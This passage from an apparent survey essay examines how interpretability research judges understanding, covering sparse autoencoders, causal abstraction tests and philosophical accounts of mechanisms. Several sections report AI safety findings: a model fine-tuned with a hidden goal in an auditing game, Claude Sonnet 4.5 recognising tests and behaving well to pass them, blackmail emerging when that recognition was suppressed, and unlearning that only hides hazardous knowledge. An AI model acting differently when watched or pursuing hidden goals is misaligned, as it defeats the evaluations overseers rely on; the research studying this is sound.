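The researchers learned more when they made a prediction about a task. They reasoned that if each SAE unit has one meaning, a probe that uses a few units should depend less on accidents of its training data than an ordinary probe, and so should do better on unfamiliar kinds of text. Nanda and colleagues report that this prediction was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing selected knowledge from a model. The team found an exception in other researchers' work, where SAEs seemed to be the better method for detecting personal information, but they were the worse method when all the data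 were in English.

SAEs were more helpful when researchers didn't know what to look for. While studying why models make things up, two researchers supervised by the team found SAE units that responded to people and things the model could recall facts about. Steering with these units could make the model invent an answer where it would normally say "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question. Nanda and colleagues concluded that SAEs are good for discovery but that researchers with a specific target usually do better to build a dataset for it, and they gave SAEs a lower priority.

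*AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, systematically compared interpretability methods with simpler ones. Prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than the interpretability methods did. This makes it harder to justify the effort of building an SAE by its ability to change behaviour, since writing an instruction takes almost no effort.

More recent work suggests that some internal methods are competitive without additional training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons already present in open models, chosen by what made them fire and what they added to the output. Steering behaviour with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. For detecting harmful text, the neurons did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained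 on labelled examples.

Developers use unlearning to make models forget hazardous information, and judge it partly by how badly the model then answers questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap also found from the neurons that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge but leave it in the network. A developer who looked only at the lower score might conclude that the danger had gone.

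#### Finding a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a more direct test of understanding, called the auditing game. One group of researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. The organisers knew the right answer, which most investigators do not, so they could tell whether an explanation was correct and not just plausible.

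The investigators were able to extract the hidden goal using SAEs, and Nanda and colleagues count this among the tool's successes. But they note that the investigators' dataset included some of the obviously suspicious documents used to train the model, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents. It is unclear whether the same approach would work on a model that had acquired a bad goal by accident, with no such documents to find.

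Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, partly answered this concern. Their tool consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

activation → description → rebuilt activation

They train the two together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool beat the baselines. The agents could also succeed without access to the model's training data, so searching it for suspicious documents can't explain the result.

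Black-box methods have done well on related tasks. For example, an investigator can write the start of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. Nanda and colleagues report that this was the best available method for getting models to reveal secret knowledge.

#### The model that noticed the tests

Perhaps the clearest case for looking inside a model comes from Anthropic's safety checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. This result was misleading because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

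Lindsey's team tried to suppress this recognition with a steering vector made from just two contrasting prompts. In its simplest form, the method takes the difference between the activations on the two prompts and subtracts a multiple of it while the model runs:

v = h(test-like prompt) − h(ordinary prompt)

h′ = h − αv

Here h is an activation, v is the steering vector and α sets how strongly the researchers apply it. When they subtracted the vector, the model behaved badly in roughly 8% of cases. SAEs did no better than this simple vector, despite years of work on them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given when the strategy came out, Nanda (2025) used the case to argue for grounding research in tasks.

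Besides evaluation awareness, the vector may have contained something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour that the researchers measured. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened but consider it important to check. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning the tests without making it blackmail anyone, so not mentioning a test is weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed it.

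The result therefore shows convincingly that the original score of 0% was misleading, but it is much weaker evidence that the true rate is 8%, because nobody knows how the model would behave if it were completely unaware of the test. The researchers also couldn't choose the best vector by its rate of misbehaviour, since that would favour vectors that made the model worse.

Later work has made the problem easier to detect. During the checks on Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that the model had recognised a test without saying so, and they supported the finding with other methods. Reading the model's words would by definition have missed these cases, so they are stronger evidence for white-box methods than another small gain on a benchmark would be.

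### Is a better score the same as understanding?

Usefulness on a stated task can't be the measure of understanding. If it were, the researchers who steered Sonnet 4.5 would have understood evaluation awareness as soon as the misalignment rate changed. Nanda and colleagues instead describe the researchers' understanding as highly incomplete, and classify the project as a use of model internals that was not interpretability at all. They count this in favour of their approach, because the project mattered even though nobody fully understood the mechanism.

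They reply to the broader worry by pointing out that a task can itself test understanding. A researcher who thinks that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal can predict that removing the direction will make the model answer requests it would normally refuse. The team found that removing it had this effect. This result supports the explanation because it would have been surprising if the explanation were wrong.

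A project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin shows how much a good test can establish. They wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length, so they compared a reasoning model with the base model it was made from.

1. On most tokens, the two models made similar predictions. The large differences came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider a step.
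2. When the researchers supplied the word "Wait", the base model was fairly good at reconsidering too. This suggested that it already had the ability and had yet to learn when to use it.
3. To test this, they let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to reconsider. At those points, a steering vector prompted the base model to do so.

The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. In this case, the score is some evidence about the model, because researchers used the explanation to decide what to build, and the explanation could easily have failed.

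But the score is still only part of the criterion. Nanda and colleagues admit that there are many ways to find a steering vector that interferes with a model's tendency to say "I don't know". The SAE units for known people and things impressed them because the search that found them made no reference to this tendency. They might have learned very little from a vector optimised for the purpose, even if it changed the answers just as much. To tell the cases apart, they had to consider how the researchers had found the intervention and what else could have produced the same result, which a table of scores would not show.

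The pragmatic view is therefore better as a test of explanations than as a definition of understanding. A useful result shows that researchers have found something real, and a long run of useless results is a reason for suspicion, but neither shows how much of the model they have explained.

Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks contain some clear structure, which drives the most important aspects of behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. The successes so far come from the clear structure, and Nanda and colleagues are willing to ignore the rest or limit the harm it can do. This concedes too much for Gao, who wants full understanding because rare failures may hide in that long tail. The concession may also be unnecessary if Cammarata is right, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that most neurons are readable even in very large models.

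### What the comparison with simple methods filters out

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging internal and black-box methods by the same test. It argues that researchers who study internals must do a lot of extra work that black-box researchers avoid. If both face the same test, the internal methods that survive will be those that happened to score well, whether or not they produced any understanding. Performance will then decide which projects continue, even though the field may say it values understanding equally.

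The essay cites natural language autoencoders as work that fails both standards. A user can't trace which part of an activation led to a particular phrase, and the description, which is written by a model, may contain fabricated details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. But the tool has beaten baselines at finding hidden goals in tests where the right answer is known, so it does not seem to fail as a practical aid. The criticism is stronger against reading a single description as a record of what the studied model was thinking.

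Stephen Casper had made the opposite case in 2023 with a parable in which engineers fix a fault in a model by inspecting the data. If the repair works, there is little reason to prefer a harder method just because it examines the network's internals. And if researchers compare internal methods only with each other, they may never learn that an easier method exists. The shutdown investigation is a real example, because several months of circuit analysis would have been a poor substitute for reading what Gemini had written.

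Both sides have a point because they are asking different questions. Someone who wants to fix a fault should use whatever method fixes it, but the repair leaves open how the network produced the fault, and knowing that may help with the next one. Comparing methods by how well they fix faults shouldn't decide whether the question of how faults arise deserves attention.

Nanda and colleagues partly accept this distinction. They insist on comparing a project's method with simpler ones if the method is its contribution, but they mainly want a prediction that could have turned out wrong if the contribution is an understanding of something important. They also welcome complicated methods, including those from ambitious reverse engineering, if they demonstrably work on an important task. Their position answers much of the objection, at least for insights that soon lead to a prediction.

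Some insights might take longer to prove useful. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that researchers can rarely say in advance how an important discovery will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had a theory. The computer scientist David Bau has also defended curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful results.

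Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be true, and say that their own team disagrees about how much undirected research to do. They want some of the field to continue with it, but they believe that curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its results justify, so their argument is about what the next researcher should work on. However, they find it hard to tell how many researchers are really pursuing ambitious reverse engineering, and therefore whether the field has too many or too few.

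Their two-week limit is also only a point at which to stop and decide, and researchers can continue if they have promising ideas. Lindsey's team at Anthropic worked more freely than that. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey found objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful during the research. One project he supervised spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before finding a direction in the activations associated with the model's usual persona. Only then did the researchers have a clear task, which was to test whether holding the model to that direction made it harder to manipulate. They might never have found the direction if they had started with the task.

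The filter could do the most harm when the simple methods are about to get worse. In 2025, reading the chain of thought was easy and often sufficient, so a white-box method that reached the same answer with much more effort would have looked like a waste of time. If models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down, as Lindsey fears, the ranking could reverse. If researchers had dropped every method that lost in 2025, they would then have to develop replacements in a hurry.

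Researchers can guard against this by changing the test conditions. For example, Nanda and colleagues suggest a way to prepare for AI whose outputs are too advanced for people to judge. Investigators would be forbidden to read a current model's outputs and could show them only to a weaker model. Researchers could also hide the chain of thought and see which methods still find the problem. A white-box method that does worse in the ordinary comparison might do better under these conditions, which would give researchers a reason to keep working on it before they urgently need it.

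## The view that understanding is a tested match with a simpler model

Some researchers have tried to define a correct explanation mathematically. They start from a complete low-level account of a neural network, which its weights and the rules for combining them already provide. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask when a simple algorithm that a person can follow faithfully describes those details.

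On this view, the algorithm and the network must give the same answers and also respond the same way when researchers make matching changes inside them. The second test is needed because many different algorithms can give the same answers.

### Two hypotheses about one sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers, a + b + c. The network might add a and b first and then c, or it might start with b + c. Both methods give the right total, so checking the network's outputs can't reveal which one it uses, if either.

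To test these possibilities, researchers write each one as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each variable from others. The a + b hypothesis becomes

s = a + b, output = s + c

and the b + c hypothesis becomes

t = b + c, output = a + t

Researchers also need a map of which part of the network holds each variable. Suppose they suspect one part holds the intermediate sum. They run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, (4, 5, 7). Then they run the base input again, but replace that part's activation with its activation from the source run. This kind of patching is called an interchange intervention.

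If the part holds a + b, the swap changes its value from 3 to 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If the part holds b + c, the swap changes its value from 5 to 12, and the network should output 1 + 12 = 13. Any other output counts against both hypotheses.

Researchers have to choose the inputs carefully, because some can't distinguish the two hypotheses. Geiger and Lu's example used the source (4, 5, 6), for which both hypotheses predict 12. For a base input (a, b, c) and a source (a′, b′, c′), the predictions are a′ + b′ + c and a + b′ + c′, which are equal whenever a′ − a = c′ − c.

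| Base | Source | Answer if the part holds a + b | Answer if the part holds b + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 7) | 12 | 13 |
| (8, 1, 5) | (2, 6, 9) | 13 | 23 |

One correct prediction could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps in which the network gives the predicted answer:

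IIA = (number of swaps where network and causal model agree) / (number of swaps)

For random digits from 0 to 9, the two hypotheses make the same prediction for about 7% of pairs. A network that stores b + c in this part would therefore score 100% on the b + c hypothesis and about 7% on the a + b hypothesis.

Geiger, Lu and their co-authors used such swaps to study networks that judge the logical relation between two sentences. A model based on BERT, an early transformer, got 88% of a difficult test set right, and its internals partly matched a tree-shaped algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. An older type of network got only 46% right, and its internals did not match the algorithm.

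### Finding where the variables are

The general definition covers the state of the whole system, not just its answer. If L is the network, H is the simple model and i is a change to the network, then

τ(L after change i) = H after change ω(i)

Here τ translates states of the network into states of the simple model, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the simple model. Researchers should get the same result whether they change the network and then translate, or translate first and then change the simple model.

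*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a match of this kind does not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive causal abstraction, therefore divides the neurons into separate groups, one for each variable and one for neurons the explanation ignores.

Trained networks rarely match a simpler model this neatly. In one standard test, the hierarchical equality task, a network is given two pairs of objects and must answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts that researchers could not find groups of neurons in a trained network that represented the result for each pair. They did find these variables after rotating the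 activations, which means describing the same activations with a different set of axes.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) automates this step. If φ is the rotation, a swap works as follows.

1. Apply φ to the activations from the base and the source.
2. Replace a few of the base's new coordinates with the source's.
3. Apply the reverse of φ, and let the network finish its calculation.

Researchers train φ to make the network's answers agree with the hypothesis as often as possible, then measure IIA on held-out pairs. Because the training favours the hypothesis, a high score is stronger evidence for the hypothesis when φ has little freedom.

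### What a score of 85% leaves open

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls a match exact when IIA is 100% and otherwise approximate, with the score measuring the degree of approximation. But the score doesn't show what kind of approximation it is.

Suppose the a + b hypothesis scores 85%. The network might always compute a + b but sometimes make mistakes after a swap because the swap leaves it in an unusual state. It might add a and b first for most inputs and use another method for the rest. The map might cover only some of the places where the network stores the sum, or the network might store a different quantity that usually leads to the same answer. Anyone predicting what the network will do on new inputs needs to know which of these is true. A score of 85% from 100 random swaps also has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

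Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger ran into this problem in a real network (*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, 2025). They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. They then used DAS at every layer to test a separate hypothesis for each number, each pair and the full sum.

Up to layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only the total. In between, the a + b hypothesis scored higher than the b + c hypothesis, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it can use a, but not c, when it processes b. But neither hypothesis was fully accurate. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that, at a given layer, the network had reached different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

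The only hypothesis with a perfect score at every layer was that the network holds a + b + c. That hypothesis is trivial because it amounts to saying that the network turns inputs into answers. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure a hypothesis's strength as well as its accuracy. Strength is the share of inputs for which the hypothesis makes a claim about an intermediate step. They also let different simple models cover different inputs.

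In a second task, the network classified short logical expressions as true or false. When the researchers required perfect accuracy, no single hypothesis covered more than half of the inputs, but one combination covered 88%. When they required only 80% accuracy, every hypothesis covered every input, so the results gave no reason to prefer one explanation over another.

### Testing what should not matter

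Interchange interventions usually test whether a change that should matter has the predicted effect. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests whether changes that should not matter have no effect. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes the replacements made in causal scrubbing as "behavior-preserving".

In the addition example, suppose again that one part of the network holds a + b. Researchers run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace that part's activation with the one from (2, 1, 9). The network should still answer 6, because a + b = 3 for both inputs. If the part holds b + c instead, its new value is 1 + 9 = 10, and the network will answer 1 + 10 = 11.

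Causal scrubbing makes such replacements throughout the network at once. For each part, researchers randomly pick another input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. The method can therefore reveal an omission that a test of one variable would miss, as it did with the standard account of the induction circuit.

As the induction work also showed, a vaguer hypothesis can score better because it leaves researchers less to replace. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure a hypothesis's strength as well as its accuracy.

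### Explanations that shorten proofs

Both kinds of test use a sample of inputs, so they can miss rare failures. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues instead used explanations to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain value.

They studied small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number in a list. A brute-force proof of such a model's accuracy runs it on every possible list. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but the number of possible lists grows very quickly with their length. Four numbers that can each take 64 values make 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million.

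Someone who understands the model can skip most of that work. The model attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output, so they can group lists that share a few important properties, such as their largest number, and check only the worst case in each group. If the model gets the worst case right, it gets the whole group right. One group for each combination of three values would make 64³ groups, or about 262,000, which is 64 times fewer than the number of lists.

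A shorter proof usually guarantees less, because the prover has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Researchers can therefore judge an explanation by the length of the proof it permits and the accuracy that proof guarantees. The proof stays long if the explanation is vague, and it guarantees little or nothing if the explanation is false. Judging explanations this way also connects the method to philosophical accounts that treat explanation as a form of compression.

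Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations more faithful to the model led to tighter bounds. The main obstacle was noise, the many small irregularities in a trained model that follow no pattern and so can't be described briefly. A proof has to allow for the worst effect each one could have, and these allowances add up until the guarantee is weak. This problem probably gets worse in larger models, which have many more parts.

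In 2026, Hadad and colleagues also used software to prove that their circuits match the full network over a range of inputs, but these proofs don't guarantee that the network gives correct answers. Neither method yet offers comparable guarantees for a commercial language model.

### A map that makes any algorithm fit

The choice of map is a bigger problem for causal abstraction than sampling error. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under five conditions, any algorithm for a task matches any network if the map φ can be any reversible function instead of a rotation.

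1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the order in which the algorithm calculates them.
5. The network solves the task.

The addition example shows why. Suppose a network gets every sum right but never computes a + b. Different inputs produce different activations, so a complex enough φ can recover the input (1, 2, 3) from its activation, calculate 1 + 2, and put the result in one of the new coordinates. For the source input (4, 5, 7), it puts 9 in that coordinate.

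After the swap, this coordinate holds 9, while the other coordinates still identify the base input as (1, 2, 3). No real input produces that combination, so whoever designs φ is free to map it back to an activation that makes the network answer 12. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists.

With a different φ, the same construction makes the network answer 13, as the b + c hypothesis predicts. Both hypotheses can therefore score 100% on a network that uses neither, because φ contains the calculation that the researchers hoped to find in the network.

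Such maps provably exist, but researchers might never find one by accident, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different complexity and compared the results. In a small network trained on the hierarchical equality task, linear maps gave a much weaker match to the natural algorithm at the third layer than at earlier ones, while complex maps gave a nearly perfect match at every layer. A researcher's conclusion about where the network stores its variables would therefore have depended on the choice of map.

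They then tried untrained networks, whose weights were random. On the same task, the most complex map still had an IIA of over 80%.

Sutter and colleagues got even more striking results with the Pythia language models, which are publicly available at many stages of training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The hypothesis was that the model first works out the order in which the two names appear and then uses that order to choose a name.

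With a complex map, untrained Pythia models of every size matched this algorithm perfectly. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect scores from the start. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A network with random weights hasn't learned any method for choosing the right name, so its perfect score is evidence only about the map.

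In the one exception, Sutter and colleagues tested the odd hypothesis that the network solves the equality task by copying the first object and doing everything else in a single step. The hypothesis scored near 50% even with complex maps. They attribute this to the maps still being too small. Geiger, Harding and Icard emphasise how difficult it was to learn the required maps, but this describes the exception better than the other results.

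Researchers had already debated a similar problem with probes. A powerful probe can learn a task by itself, so its success may reveal little about what a network represents. Researchers proposed several ways to account for a probe's complexity but never agreed on one. Interchange interventions were supposed to improve on probes by testing what the network uses, but a match found with a powerful enough map may also reveal little about the network.

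### Restricting the map

If researchers allow only rotations, which are a kind of linear map, the theorem no longer applies and the results look more sensible. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance and approached 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues found this intuitively reassuring but could not give a formal reason to prefer linear maps.

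The restriction is safe only if networks represent the relevant variables linearly, and some don't. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that use the direction of a vector to represent a symbol and its length to represent the symbol's position. But in 2025 they knew of no pretrained language model that represented a causal variable non-linearly.

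*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proved that even simple, linear maps can produce a false match by combining two unrelated directions in the activations. One direction separates the inputs into two groups, and the other changes the output. The network itself doesn't have to connect them.

For example, English verb forms do not depend on the subject's gender. Suppose a network stores gender in the first coordinate of its activation and uses the second to choose between "is" and "are", with positive values leading to "are". It then chooses "is" for both "The man next to the counter", with activation (−1, −0.5), and "The woman next to the counter", with activation (1, −0.5).

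Now suppose that researchers swap the value along a diagonal direction u, halfway between the two coordinates:

h′ = h_base + [u · (h_source − h_base)] u, with u = (1, 1)/√2

The two activations differ by (2, 0), and the component of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding that component to the activation for "man" gives (0, 0.5), so the network now predicts "are". The swap created this connection between gender and the verb, but the result makes it look as though the network itself uses gender to choose the verb.

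Sutter, Yao and their co-authors found such a false match in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. Their method, a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, is only slightly more flexible than the usual one.

Nobody would propose that gender determines the verb, so this false match is harmless. The second case is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from 7 + 4 to the tens column. The hypothesis, taken from an established benchmark for interpretability methods, was that language models store this carried one as a variable. If so, replacing the variable's value during 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

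Llama 3.1 8B, a larger language model, gets over 99% of such sums right, but researchers using rotations had failed to find the variable. The slightly more flexible map seemed to find it. But when Sutter and colleagues examined the two coordinates, they found that one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while moving along a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10.

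They then removed both coordinates from the model's activations, and its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need these coordinates to add, although other parts of the network may have compensated. They could also use the same carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense if the signal represents a carried 1.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) applies a stricter limit, using linear maps that cannot stretch an activation. This would block constructions that work by amplifying a small difference, but not every false match. Rotations don't stretch activations either, and Sutter, Yao and their co-authors proved that rotations can produce false matches, though under narrower conditions.

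Geiger, Harding and Icard defend causal abstraction in a different way. They accept that, with no limits on the map, a network implements any algorithm that meets the theorem's conditions. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already made a similar argument, that under a loose enough definition of computation, ordinary physical objects carry out computations nobody would attribute to them. Geiger and colleagues conclude that implementing an algorithm is a minimal condition, and that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do on inputs not yet examined.

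There is some evidence that this requirement works. When Sutter, Minder and their co-authors trained a complex map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it scored low. The map had passed ordinary tests on new sentences, so the new inputs have to differ in a way that matters to the hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues also cite research in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task.

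Researchers can add a simple check by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the map scores as well there, the original score is not evidence that training produced the algorithm. This check would not catch every false match, since a trained network may contain directions that an untrained one lacks. To catch the rest, researchers also need to remove the supposed variable and see whether performance suffers.

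On this view, understanding the induction circuit requires a causal model with variables for the previous token and the token to copy, and a restricted map from these variables to particular attention heads. Swapping the variables' values between texts must change the network's predictions as the causal model specifies, including for kinds of text not used to find the map.

How far a match must generalise depends on what people want from it. Geiger and colleagues accept that someone who cares only about one network's behaviour on a fixed set of inputs would need little more than a map that gives full control over that behaviour. But they add that people almost never want only this. Most want to know how a system will behave in new situations or after further training. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on the map to differ between systems and tasks.

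## The view that understanding depends on the question and the person asking

For Geiger and colleagues, the purpose of an explanation influences how strictly researchers should test it. Some philosophers, and interpretability researchers who draw on their work, argue that purpose also affects which parts a good explanation should mention, how much detail it needs and who has to be able to follow it.

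### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

In the philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) draws this idea from Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) and from later work by Craver and by Bechtel and Abrahamsen.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast two explanations of why a metal rod gets longer when heated. One appeals to a general law, that all metals expand with heat. The other gives the mechanism, which is that the atoms vibrate more vigorously and so sit further apart on average. Both are true, but only the mechanistic explanation describes how heat makes the rod longer. It also gives an engineer some idea of what to change to get a different result.

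Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. Most work on explainable AI chooses a technique to suit a particular situation, for example to tell a rejected applicant what would have changed the decision. Kästner and Crook think this is useful but doesn't show how the system works as a whole.

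They give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness, and pointing out that the label influenced the answer doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

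Biologists find mechanisms by combining several activities, and Kästner and Crook identify the same ones in the study of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier.

1. **Decomposition** breaks a phenomenon into simpler functions. Here, the network detects short edges, combines them into lines and early curves, and combines those into full curves.
2. **Localisation** assigns each function to a part. The researchers grouped neurons in the early layers by what they responded to, then traced their connections back to the input. They also used artificial images to rule out the possibility that the neurons were detecting particular curved objects.
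3. **Recomposition** rebuilds the mechanism. One researcher set the weights of a new circuit by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did.

The original circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences.

For Kästner and Crook, a system is opaque to someone who lacks knowledge that matters for their purposes, so the same network can be opaque to a safety inspector and clear enough to a casual user. They suggest that a full mechanistic study may be worth the effort only when the stakes are high.

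### More than one way to divide a network

Interpretability researchers often contrast their work with the study of behaviour, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs. Williams and colleagues consider this contrast misleading. Researchers have to describe a behaviour carefully before they can look for its mechanism, and unusual errors can suggest what to look for. For example, if a model's wrong sums were nearly always off by exactly 10, researchers would have good reason to investigate how it carries digits.

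They also question the assumption that every network has one true decomposition. Larger SAEs often split a unit into several narrower ones, and many researchers take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the network's real features. But biological mechanisms exist at several levels, as with the heart and its valves, and biologists don't ask which level is correct.

Williams and colleagues therefore recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models of the same thing, each suited to a different aim. A decomposition of a neural network that helps a developer control its outputs may not be the best one for detecting deception.

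*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) presents the same situation as a problem, because if SAE features are not a unique decomposition, the evidence leaves open what the mechanisms are. The comparison with biology doesn't remove this problem. Nobody has to choose between cells and organs because biologists can explain how cells make up an organ. Researchers with two SAEs of different sizes still have to show that the units of one fit together into the units of the other.

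### The coffee unit that responds to coffins

Williams and colleagues use a distinction from the philosophy of mind to separate the two senses of "feature". A vehicle is the thing that represents, and its content is what it represents. The printed word "cat" is a vehicle made of ink, and its content is an animal. In a network, the vehicle might be a neuron or a direction in the activations, and the content might be the Golden Gate Bridge.

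Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) give a case where mixing these up would mislead. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, they tested publicly available SAEs on Llama 3.1. The title refers to a unit labelled "coffee" that also activates on "coffins".

The usual way of labelling units makes such surprises possible. A language model reads passages on which a unit activates and writes a label describing what they have in common. It then uses the label to predict the unit's activation on other passages, and the label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Ronge and colleagues point out that the label therefore depends only on when the unit activates, not on how the unit affects the output of the model being studied.

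Suppose a monitoring tool reports that "the coffee feature" is active while a model writes about a funeral. The tool has detected only that a unit is active, but anyone who takes "feature" to mean the content will conclude that the model is representing coffee. The unit might represent coffee and have activated by mistake, it might respond to the letters the two words share, or the model might not use it at all. The misunderstanding would matter much more if the label were "deception" and an investigator treated the unit's activity as proof that a model was deceiving someone.

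Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for deciding what an activation represents. The activation must carry information about a property, and the model must use that information. The activation must also be able to misrepresent, meaning that inserting it makes the model treat an input as having the property when the input lacks it. A label written from sample passages gives evidence only about the first condition. Researchers need ablation and patching to test the other two.

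Work on lie detection shows that such distinctions can change what researchers do. Two teams reported that probes could detect from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and one of them described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the probes generalised poorly, and argued that a state isn't a belief unless the system uses it to guide its behaviour. According to Williams and colleagues, this criticism led Marks and Tegmark to build new datasets and test whether changing the activations changed the model's outputs.

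### Marr's three levels

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) borrow a framework from David Marr, who argued that a complex neural system needs explaining at three levels. Their simplest example is a cash register.

| Level | What it describes | Cash register | A deceptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What the system does | It adds prices | What counts as deception, and when the model deceives |
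| Algorithmic | The steps and representations it uses | It adds decimal digits from the right and carries | How the model represents the truth and combines it with an intention to deceive |
| Implementation | The parts that carry out the steps | Gears or a silicon chip | Which layers, attention heads or neurons do the work |

Someone can know a lot about one level and little about the others. Biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but He et al. note that the map alone was not enough to explain how the worm behaves.

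The levels also constrain each other. Knowing that a machine adds prices narrows the search for its algorithm, and knowing what its parts can do rules out some algorithms. If descriptions of a network at two levels conflict, at least one is wrong.

He and colleagues find that interpretability researchers concentrate on implementation and neglect the computational level. This is a problem in the study of deception. Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing a false belief, but a model can also state a falsehood as a joke, in role play or by mistake. Researchers who haven't decided what separates these cases from deception could find a circuit that is active in all of them and wrongly label it a deception circuit.

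### Which explanations are better?

Even when researchers agree on the question and the level, they may have several explanations to choose from. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address this in two papers from 2025.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's first paper defines what counts as a mechanistic explanation of a network. The explanation must concern the network itself and not the larger system around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, trace a chain of causes without gaps, and make predictions that could prove false. This definition excludes reading a model's chain of thought, even though DeepMind's team solved the shutdown puzzle that way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not claim that work outside the definition is less valuable.

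They also connect understanding with compression. A long table of a pendulum's positions is hard to grasp, but an equation and a starting position can reproduce it and predict later positions. Compression alone isn't enough, since zipping a file wouldn't help most people understand it. People must also be able to use the shorter description, and it must work for new cases.

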